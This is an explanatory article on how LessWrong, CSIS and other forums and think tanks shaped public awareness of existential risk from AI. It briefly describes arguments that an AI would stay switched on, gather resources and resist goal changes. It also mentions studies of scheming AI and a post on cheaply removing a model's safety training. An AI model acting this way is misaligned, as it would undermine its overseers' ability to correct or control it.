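# How LessWrong, CSIS and other forums and think tanks have shaped public awareness of existential risk from AI

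## Forums, think tanks and what public awareness means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that a panel of experts writes for governments, the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good worried in the 1950s and 1960s about machines escaping human control. For decades afterwards, only a small circle of researchers, philosophers and enthusiasts took up the subject. Newspapers, legislators and pollsters now address it regularly. Online forums, chiefly LessWrong, and policy think tanks, among them the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, contributed to that change. How much they contributed is hard to say, and depends on what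 counts as awareness and as proof.

### The argument and the doubts

The argument starts with the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Nobody can write down exactly what people want from such a system, and training can produce goals that its developers never intended. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal from being changed, since all of these help it succeed. The argument then supposes that AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, and does so quickly because AI systems help to improve AI systems. People who discovered that its goals were wrong might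 no longer be able to correct it or turn it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning in much this order and separates it from the danger that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

Some experts dispute the argument because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Loss of control would also require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has been given the access to do it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, concludes that current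 and near-term models may have some of these properties but that the supporting studies are weak. The review attributes the weak evidence to immature testing methods and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds evidence of component abilities, but not of systems that could cause a full loss of control.

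Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru raise another objection, which does not depend on whether the argument is true. They say that talk of extinction diverts effort from the harms that AI already causes through misinformation, biased outputs and loss of privacy, and that it benefits the companies that build the systems. If they are right, greater public awareness of existential risk does some harm, and the organisations that spread it are partly to blame.

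### A forum and a think tank

A discussion forum is a website where members write for one another and judge one another's writing. A think tank researches policy and tries to inform or influence the people who make it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practise better reasoning, and it became a main meeting point for people worried about AI. CSIS, a think tank founded in 1962, has more than 275 full-time staff and works on defence, foreign policy, economic security, technology and development.

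| | LessWrong | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Anyone who registers and gets past the moderators | Salaried scholars, many of them former officials, and outside affiliates |
| Audience | Other members, AI researchers, curious visitors | Congress, the executive branch, allied governments, the press |
| Funding | Mostly private donations to its owner, Lightcone Infrastructure | Companies, foundations, governments and individuals |
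| Review | Moderators screen newcomers; members vote | Professional hiring, internal conflict-of-interest rules, bipartisan commissions |
| Output | Essays and comment threads | Reports, testimony, private briefings, events, podcasts |

The row on review matters most for the kind of idea each place can produce. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, moderators read every first post and comment before it appears and hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. After that, votes move a text up or down, and members who have received more upvotes have stronger votes. Someone with no degree or employer can therefore find serious readers for a strange argument if they write in a way those readers respect. The drawback is insularity. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues carried out an ethnographic study of the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.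 *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports their finding that close networks and shared jargon gave a fairly small group outsized influence on policy, led to heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and created a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

CSIS also depends on its reputation, but with a different public. It says in its *Ethics & Accountability* statement that it does not lobby, that its scholars are independent, and that every commission it assembles has one Republican and one Democratic co-chair. By this account, officials listen because they want to understand an issue and trust the scholar. An institution that needs both parties to listen has good reason to avoid claims that either would find outlandish, which for many years probably included the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

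Funding raises questions about both CSIS and LessWrong. CSIS's *Corporations* list of donors for the 2025 fiscal year puts Amazon at $250,000 or more, Google and Microsoft at $100,000 or more, and Meta and Nvidia at $50,000 or more. All five have a direct interest in AI policy. Their donations do not show that they shaped any report, and CSIS publishes the names so that readers can judge. LessWrong's funding is less secure. In a December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, said it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both organisations. It is listed at $100,000 or more on CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* list, and it offered to top up gifts to Lightcone by 12.5%. So when a forum and a think tank take up the same subject, a common donor may have encouraged both, without either having persuaded the other.

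In political science, an epistemic community is a network of people who share methods, assumptions and standards of evidence and whose expertise policymakers draw on. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), such communities are more persuasive if they can reach top decision-makers, arrive early enough to set the terms of the debate, and have aims that fit what institutions already value. LessWrong's members were early, and a think tank like CSIS can offer access to officials and a fit with their institutions.

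### Four measures of public opinion

"Public awareness" can refer to at least four things, and surveys that measure one of them often get quoted as if they measured another.

Spontaneous awareness means naming AI as a possible cause of human extinction without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that wants the public to know about the danger, measures it by asking Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Answers that mention AI, robots or computers count, but "technology" does not. Prompted concern means expressing worry after a question mentions the danger. Salience is how much attention a person or government gives an issue compared with other issues. Support for a policy means agreeing with a particular measure, such as a government-ordered pause in AI development.

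Ruth, an invented survey respondent from Ohio, is asked for three possible causes of extinction. She writes nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, so she scores zero on spontaneous awareness of the risk from AI. When the next question asks how worried she is that AI could escape human control, she ticks "very worried", which is a high score on prompted concern. Salience is close to zero, because the cost of living and health care matter most to her in the coming election and AI would not make her top ten. Yet her support for government action is high, because she agrees that the government should pause development of the most powerful systems until they are safe. A newspaper could use her real answers as evidence that the public is alarmed or that it has barely noticed.

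Real samples show the same gap. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, includes Observatory figures for the United States. In these, spontaneous awareness rose from 7% to 15%, while support for a pause rose from 56% to 66%. If the later figures describe the same respondents, at least half the sample backed a pause without having thought of AI as a cause of extinction.

Each measure can mislead. The three-event question misses people who would have put AI fourth, and it counts people who wrote "robots" with a film in mind. Questions about worry encourage agreement, since few people like to seem careless about a catastrophe that a pollster has just described. Salience is harder to change, and it probably matters more in politics because a legislator has little reason to spend a year on a bill about something that voters rank twentieth. CSIS has described its aim as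 raising the "knowledge, awareness, and salience" of policy issues among "relevant stakeholders and the interested public". That group perhaps numbers in the thousands, so a national poll could miss a complete change of mind among them.

### How an idea reaches the public

Recruitment is the slowest way for specialists' ideas about AI risk to reach everyone else. Someone reads essays on a forum, is persuaded, and takes a job at an AI laboratory, a foundation or a ministry, where colleagues who would never have visited the forum hear the argument from someone they know. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he founded LessWrong. According to the site's guide, one of his motives was that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Books spread ideas faster and give reviewers and officials a single work to cite, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did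 for the arguments about AI. Journalism reaches far more people than recruitment or books, but it shortens the arguments and also reports objections to them. Swoboda and colleagues remark that critics of the existential-risk argument have made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and rarely in academic journals.

Open letters make news through their list of signatures, even when they contain no new argument. The signatures put opinions that people had voiced in private on the public record, where a reporter can count them. People take warnings from insiders seriously because of what the insiders know and what they give up by speaking. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said he was leaving Google, mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. His resignation did as much as his reasoning to make people listen.

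Expert testimony and events for officials are meant for a much smaller audience. The Wadhwani AI Center, CSIS's programme on AI policy, says it advises the US government through congressional testimony, private briefings and published reports. A briefing can lead to a change in the law without affecting public opinion.

The routes also lead into one another. A forum reader may join an AI laboratory, sign a letter, resign, give an interview and testify to a committee, and it is then hard to tell which step changed a particular senator's or voter's mind.

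### What counts as evidence of a cause

Most claims of influence come from the organisations themselves, which have an interest in taking credit. CSIS says that one of its panels led to the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law that reorganised the American military command. In an appeal for funds, Lightcone claimed around 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the near future whose website it had built. These claims may be fair, but outsiders cannot check them. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, the political scientist Abelson quotes the head of a Canadian think tank who told him that measuring its impact on policy was "virtually impossible". Press coverage is also a poor measure, since Abelson's research, as the University of Western Ontario reported it, found think tanks less influential than their visibility in the news suggests.

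A claim that a forum or think tank changed public opinion must at least fit the order of events. A report published in June cannot have caused a change in opinion in May. But a report that came out before a change did not necessarily cause it, because many other things also happened before then.

A traceable citation is stronger evidence. If a senator reads out a think tank's figure in a hearing, or a bill repeats an unusual definition from a forum post, the text did reach the speaker or drafter. *Getting the message across*, a study in the journal *Public Choice*, draws on citations of think tanks in congressional speeches and committee testimony. But citations can overstate or understate influence. Politicians quote research to support positions they already hold, and a private briefing may persuade an official who never mentions it.

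The best evidence of a campaign's effect comes from a comparison group of people who are as similar as possible but did not encounter the campaign. For example, the share of residents who worry about AI might rise from 40% to 50% in a town where campaigners hold a series of talks. In a similar town without talks, it might rise from 40% to 48% over the same weeks because residents of both towns saw the same alarming news story. The talks would then account for about two points of the rise, but someone who surveyed only the first town would credit them with all ten.

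Most published figures on awareness of AI risk come from surveys with no comparison group. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto reported the Existential Risk Observatory's result for December 2025, and by August 2026 the same question produced 34%. With about 300 respondents each time, a ten-point rise is probably more than sampling error. The Observatory offers only a personal feeling that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems may have caused it. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effects of those from the effect of campaigning.

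The critics who call existential risk a distraction face the same test. One version of their argument holds that talk of extinction fed the boom in AI investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this and suggest a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk, but the reply does not depend on who makes it.)

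Even when an organisation's influence is well documented, the outcome might have been the same without it. On Think Tanks, a website about the sector, complains that evaluators rarely ask what would have happened if the organisation had never done its study, and suggests that somebody else would have done it eventually. For AI risk that is a serious possibility. Turing and Good had the core of the idea long before any forum existed, and systems that alarm their own developers would presumably have drawn attention without help from essays. A forum might still have mattered by starting the discussion ten years sooner, or by establishing the terms people use in it.

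Experiments can settle part of this. Researchers can show an article to a random half of their participants and measure how it affects them, but this doesn't show how many people would otherwise have read it or how long the effect lasts. When a letter has made headlines everywhere, there is no unexposed group left for comparison. Researchers then have to work like historians, using dated documents and named people who can say what changed their minds, and looking hard for other places where those people could have met the idea. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, faced this problem in China. He told an interviewer that the risks people there wanted to discuss were sorted almost exactly as a LessWrong post would sort them. He did not know "how much of that is causal", and he noted that there had been a good deal of unofficial dialogue on AI safety, which could have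 carried the same vocabulary.

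## LessWrong: its origins, its rules and what its members discussed

The kind of post Clifford had in mind comes from an online discussion older than LessWrong. It began on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, existential risk and transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky, who had created the list, often complained that the people he argued with there could not reason properly. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, then gave up and turned to AI safety research. When that also went slowly, he decided to train other people to think well, hoping that some would eventually help with AI.

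Yudkowsky did the teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. For about two years he posted almost daily on probability, self-deception, evolution and the design of minds. Readers call these essays the Sequences. He later estimated that 60% of their content was standard, 25% was available elsewhere to anyone who looked hard, and 15% was original. In February 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, where other people could also post. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog. The rationalist community is the movement that formed around LessWrong and related blogs.

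Many early members found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a story Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010 in which Harry, raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, applies the experimental method to magic. A quarter of the 1,636 readers who answered a 2013 survey had discovered the forum this way. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many of the best-known writers then left for their own blogs or for the offline community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the forum was shrinking when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Activity reached its lowest point in 2016 and 2017.

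A new team relaunched the site in late 2017. LessWrong then had full-time developers instead of volunteers for the first time, according to *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019). The team also built the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective companion site for technical research, whose posts all appear on LessWrong too. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and widened its work, according to a page on the EA Forum. (The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good.) Lightcone now also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

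### Size and money

The relaunch worked. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone's 2024 appeal for funds, puts the growth in activity since 2017 at four to five times, with many measures peaking in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. In 2025 the site had 22 million page views and about 4.2 million unique users, almost twice as many users as in previous years. Far fewer people take part; Lightcone roughly estimates that the site has between 3,000 and 30,000 active users.

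Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in December 2025 that chatbots seemed to send LessWrong hundreds to thousands of visitors a day. Chatbots also help people write bad posts. New submissions have more than tripled, and many break the forum's rules on AI-written text.

LessWrong and Lightcone's smaller projects used about $1.7 million in donations in 2025. Lighthaven nearly paid for itself, apart from a $1 million interest payment deferred from 2024. Lightcone wanted to raise $2 million for 2026, and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows that it raised $1,457,155, just enough to avoid closing. Foundations used to cover more of the cost. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given LessWrong and its owner more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. The Future Fund collapsed with its parent,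 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has stopped giving to Lightcone, so private donors now provide most of the money.

### How a post gains attention

A LessWrong moderator reads a new user's first submission before anyone else can. According to the site's guide for new users, moderators look for a clear introduction, a grasp of the basics taught in the Sequences, and some sign that the writer knows what members have already said on the subject. The bar is higher for posts about AI. Moderators give feedback to writers they turn down, and newly accepted writers can at first publish only one post a week and three comments a day.

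The moderators then decide whether the essay belongs on the front page. According to LessWrong's list of frequently asked questions, a front-page post has to interest most members, stay relevant after the week's news has passed, and try to explain something rather than persuade. Everything else counts as a personal blog post, which visitors to the homepage don't see unless they change a setting. An essay that urged readers to support a bill in Congress would probably end up there, since LessWrong's owners designed the site to be a poor place to run a campaign.

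Next, members vote. Each member has a score called karma, the sum of the votes that other people have cast on their posts and comments. One click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the weight of each at different levels of karma:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
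| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Votes on LessWrong count for more when they come from members with more karma. If ten newcomers upvote an essay, they add ten points to its score, but a single member with 25,000 karma can cancel all ten. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they want to see more comments like it, but posts don't have this separate agreement vote.

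The homepage ranks posts by karma and age, using the same formula as the technology site Hacker News, so a new post needs early votes to stay in view. Readers can also use tags to see more or less of a subject. One user pointed out that the default settings favour the tags for rationality and for understanding the world, presumably to stop posts about AI from dominating the page. In 2025 Lightcone added a feed that mixes recent and old posts and is meant to suit each reader's interests.

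About three times a week, the moderators "curate" a front-page post they consider especially good, which puts it at the top of the homepage and sends it to a mailing list. The list had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them opened the email. Curation probably brings an unknown writer's essay more readers than any number of newcomers' votes would. A good essay can also attract readers for years, because most of the site's traffic goes to posts more than a year old.

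These rules reward long, careful essays by people who have read the same earlier essays as their audience. They are harder on AI experts who are unfamiliar with the site. They may also favour opinions that established members already hold, because popular writers gain karma and then have more say over what becomes popular. *Revisiting the karma system* makes this complaint about the EA Forum, which has similar rules. Its author already had a strong vote worth five points after writing fewer than a dozen full posts. Lightcone's December 2025 appeal reprints comments from a harsher critic, who thinks that weighted voting encourages groupthink and that separate blogs would serve the community better.

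One member defends the weights, recalling that they were meant partly to keep a rush of newcomers from swamping the site's culture. Such a rush came in 2023. An outsider could test some of the criticism by looking for good work among the rejected submissions, which Lightcone publishes, but there is no record of essays that people never wrote because they expected a cold reception.

### Who the members are

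The 2023 community survey had 558 respondents, with a median age of 29. About 89% recorded their sex at birth as male, 79% were white and half lived in the United States. Two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, 57% worked in computing and 67% were atheists. On politics, 32% chose liberal, 25% libertarian and 22% social democratic.

The respondents were volunteers who noticed the survey and cared enough to finish it. Even if all of them were active users, they made up between 2% and 19% of the site's active users by Lightcone's estimate, and people who only read the site are probably almost entirely missing. Turnout also has little to do with the size of the forum, since 3,060 people answered the survey in 2016, when activity was near its lowest.

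A sample like this can still reveal a very large imbalance. If half the active members were women, men would have to be about eight times as likely as women to fill in the form, which is hard to believe. But the sample can't show whether the share of men is 80% or 90%, or whether the membership's makeup has changed by a few percentage points since an earlier survey. The average IQ of 134, which outsiders like to quote, is nearly useless because only a quarter of respondents gave a figure, and people with high scores have more reason to report them.

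### What members wrote about AI

Most posts on LessWrong now concern AI, as one reader complained in a comment on the guide for new users. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study that David Harket posted on the forum, examines how these discussions changed when ChatGPT was released. The researchers collected posts tagged for AI risk and alignment from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, one year either side of the release. They found 901 posts by 454 authors and kept 884 posts after cleaning the data.

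The researchers first used a program to sort the posts and comments into 108 topics, then chose two whose activity had changed noticeably around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They closely read 20 popular texts from those topics, and then six more posts, and found two prominent ways of talking about risk.

In what the paper calls the abstract framing, the danger comes from a future AI itself, and the argument is philosophical. One post argues that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out. The "paperclips" of the title refer to a classic example of this kind, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. In the tangible framing, the danger comes from people who misuse existing systems, and the argument rests on experiments. For example, one post describes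 spending less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that anyone could download.

To measure the balance between the two, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each framing. They used a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared each post with every example. A post's score for a framing was

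score = 0.7 × (similarity to the closest example) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32 examples).

The researchers put each post in the category with the higher score and used that score as a measure of confidence. They also subtracted the abstract score from the tangible score to get a "tangible lean". A post that scored 0.42 for tangible and 0.35 for abstract would count as tangible, with a confidence of 0.42 and a lean of +0.07.

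To check the method, three people sorted 40 posts separately and then agreed on an answer for each. The classifier matched that answer 85% of the time, while any two of the people agreed with each other about 80% of the time. With only 40 posts, the classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. People disagreed because many posts contained both framings. Half of the classifier's mistakes were on posts where its confidence was below 0.25.

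After ChatGPT's release, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The researchers put more trust in a stricter calculation, which dropped posts with a confidence below 0.35 and kept 55% of the total. By that calculation, the average lean moved 0.044 towards tangible risk, or 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A random post from the later year would lean further towards tangible risk than a random post from the earlier year about 61% of the time. On the usual scale, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, the effect is somewhat less than medium, though the researchers describe it as medium-to-large. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the effect was 0.29, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only posts with a confidence of at least 0.45.

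A flaw in the study's design could account for part of the result. One of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT. Nobody could write about ChatGPT before it existed, so posts from the second year had an extra way to resemble the tangible examples, and the formula gives most of its weight to the closest match. The study also has no comparison group. Many new people joined in 2023, so the change may reflect who was writing as much as what older members thought.

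The researchers report that most authors wrote in both framings, and conclude that the forum had not split into camps. When they included uncertain cases, 94% of authors appeared in both categories, but among the most clear-cut posts only 2.3% did. The 94% figure is puzzling because, if at most 39.5% of 884 posts were tangible, there were no more than about 350 of them, too few for 94% of some 450 authors to have written one each. The researchers may have counted a single post in both categories, or left out authors with few posts. The figure is weak support for their conclusion, which may well be right anyway, since so many posts mixed the framings.

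The direction of the change, which is more believable than its size, suggests that members paid attention to the same events as everyone else. By 2023 LessWrong's members were reacting to AI news as well as supplying ideas to the people who made and reported it.

### An epistemic community and the charge of insularity

Ahmed and colleagues regard LessWrong as part of a larger epistemic community for AI safety, which formed as people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future came together. They open with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community that influenced these choices is also shaping what companies, academics, journalists and governments think about AI.

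They describe four mechanisms that hold the community together. Through online community-building, forums and career advisers draw people in and teach them the shared ideas. Forecasting turns those ideas into dates and probabilities that members can compare, and research papers turn them into technical problems. Prize competitions offer money for work on questions the organisers consider important. Each mechanism helps the others, because a forecast of powerful AI within a few years makes a career in safety look urgent, and new recruits go on to write papers and enter competitions.

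Most academic fields have something like these mechanisms, and their existence doesn't show that the field's beliefs are false. The worry is that the same small circle may supply the authors, readers, employers and funders, leaving nobody outside it able to object. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, makes this charge. Transformer discloses in the article that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The article describes funders and researchers who live, work and date within a few buildings in a few cities, where groupthink can pass for truth. It also quotes researchers who compare recent studies of AI systems that scheme against their users with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when people who badly wanted a result read too much into their evidence.

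Many alignment researchers publish first or only on the forum, which makes it part of the problem in this account. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why they avoided the usual conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger warned on LessWrong that its members' confident claims led some established academics to place them at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", the point at which people know least and feel most certain. Even professional alignment researchers have to earn the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

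Members give several reasons for posting on the forum rather than publishing academically. Academics had shut them out because, Krueger says, most considered the subject "very fringe" until recently. Conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has problems too, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT. A former philosophy student who had published on the same questions in academic journals said, in a comment Lightcone reprinted, that each paper took about ten times as long to write as a post, and then years to appear and draw replies from strangers.

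These answers explain why people use the forum, but they don't answer the objection that outsiders rarely check the work. Evidence that outsiders use the forum would be a better reply to the charge of insularity, and there is some. One of Lightcone's donors says that David Bau, a well-known professor who studies the inner workings of AI models, sometimes introduces students to the field with a LessWrong post on the "logit lens", a way of seeing what a model would predict partway through its calculations. But researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community keep reinventing methods the field had already published.

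### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the community's beliefs as well as its habits. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the kind found on LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. The first four all hope that technology will transform human beings or spread them through space, and longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members and money, have ideas that descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AI that can do almost anything. They place people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction in the same tradition. They want developers to build narrower systems for defined purposes,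 which engineers can test.

LessWrong's history supports part of this. SL4 was a transhumanist mailing list, and LessWrong has hosted posts on transhumanism and on what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. It also attracted some followers of neoreaction, an anti-democratic political philosophy that Yudkowsky has strongly rejected. The surveys suggest a looser group than the acronym implies. In 2016 only 22% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, and 28 people out of 3,060 (less than 1%) called themselves neoreactionaries. Self-description is limited evidence, though, because people can absorb a tradition without using its name.

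Ozy Brennan, a blogger from the rationalist community, replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label hides large disagreements among the people it covers. The most obvious is over AI, which some of them want to build as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop. A more basic reply is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. An argument about what an AI would do with the wrong goal should be judged by its steps, whoever first made it. Origins are more relevant to whose interests the community had in mind when it decided which dangers to prioritize.

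### Roko's basilisk and the forum's public image

Many people outside these debates knew LessWrong mainly for "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment named after the mythical creature that kills with a glance. In July 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might torture simulated copies of people who had known that it could exist and had not helped to build it. The threat of this punishment was supposed to give people in the present a reason to help. Yudkowsky thought the post could distress readers, so he deleted it and banned the subject for five years, which made it famous. Journalists and academics wrote about it, and the ban made it easy to assume that members took the threat seriously, although one deleted post is poor evidence that they did.

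Later stories damaged the forum's image more seriously. Ziz LaSota, a former commenter, founded a breakaway group, the Zizians, which has since been linked to a series of killings. LessWrong and related meetups had banned the group for aggressive behaviour. The press began to scrutinise the wider community more closely again in 2026.

Some members worry that this reputation may hurt their cause. The former philosophy student who praised the forum's quick feedback also wondered whether the future might depend on powerful people taking AI risk seriously, and whether they might be more likely to do so if the warnings came from famous professors rather than "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". If so, he wrote, it might have been better if the site had never existed, though he still gave Lightcone $10,000.

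## How forum arguments reached AI laboratories, books and the press, 2000 to 2022

Famous professors eventually took up the warning about existential risk from AI. In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed one such warning. Such people and the founders of the leading AI laboratories are linked to Yudkowsky's circle in several ways. Citations and first-hand statements support some of these links, but for others there is little more evidence than that the people had met.

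### The Singularity Institute

In July 2000, before he started LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The name refers to a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The founders wanted to speed up the arrival of AI, but Yudkowsky later began to worry that a superintelligent system might be dangerous. From 2005, when it started work in Silicon Valley, the institute concentrated on that danger.

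From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at first with help from Stanford University and money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism, a description unlikely to have attracted many computer scientists. But the summits let people who hoped to build advanced AI meet people who could pay for it.

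LessWrong brought recruits to the institute. In its review of 2009, quoted in the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute reported that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it through the forum. The institute was advertising its achievements, but it was well placed to know how its fellows had found it.

The Singularity Institute remained small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name and the Singularity Summit, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced in April 2013 that MIRI would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Other people brought existential risk from AI to the newspapers a year later.

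### What Bostrom's book took from earlier writing

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Many of its main ideas had appeared before, some of them online. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom developed this into what he called instrumental convergence. He also borrowed and credited Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", which held that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

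Ideas also travelled from academic writing to the forum. The AI that turns everything into paperclips, now a LessWrong cliché, comes from a paper Bostrom published in 2003, six years before the forum opened. Yudkowsky's best-known academic text on AI risk was a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom's citations document his debt to Yudkowsky, but that debt is to a circle that existed before LessWrong, so the forum deserves only part of the credit.

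Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave busy people something respectable to read and recommend. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told his Twitter followers that it was worth reading and that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Evidence of a book's influence is rarely clearer than this, though Musk may already have been worried about AI.

### The 2014 article and the 2015 letter

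Hawking and Russell wrote their April 2014 article with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. The article came out a few months before *Superintelligence*, so the published book can't have prompted it.

Russell had known about Yudkowsky's work for years. The third edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in December 2009, was the first to cite Yudkowsky and to mention "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that is safe for humanity. The citation shows that Russell had come across the argument, but not that Yudkowsky persuaded him. Russell had other sources, and in 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe credited Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

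The link through Tegmark is stronger. In the spring of 2014 he and several others, including Jaan Tallinn, founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, has said that Yudkowsky's essays drew him to the subject, and he became one of its main donors.

In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, which Hawking, Musk, Russell and Norvig signed. The letter called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. It did not mention extinction, so a researcher who thought talk of superintelligence was silly could agree with it and sign. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what the signatories believed about existential risk.

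Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and it announced the first recipients in July. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the Puerto Rico meeting the turning point when leading academics began to pay attention to AI risk. He was not a neutral judge, but the grants gave academics a practical reason to work on the subject, whatever they thought of its origins.

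### What the laboratories' founders have said

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, has the best-documented connection to these forums. He had earlier won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his work on theories of machine intelligence. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

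In the same interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME that he had first made this prediction more than two decades ago, well before LessWrong existed, so he can't have got the idea that advanced AI was coming from the forum, though he did find an audience there.

The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky also helped to connect DeepMind with Thiel, who became an early investor. In February 2023, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. He added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

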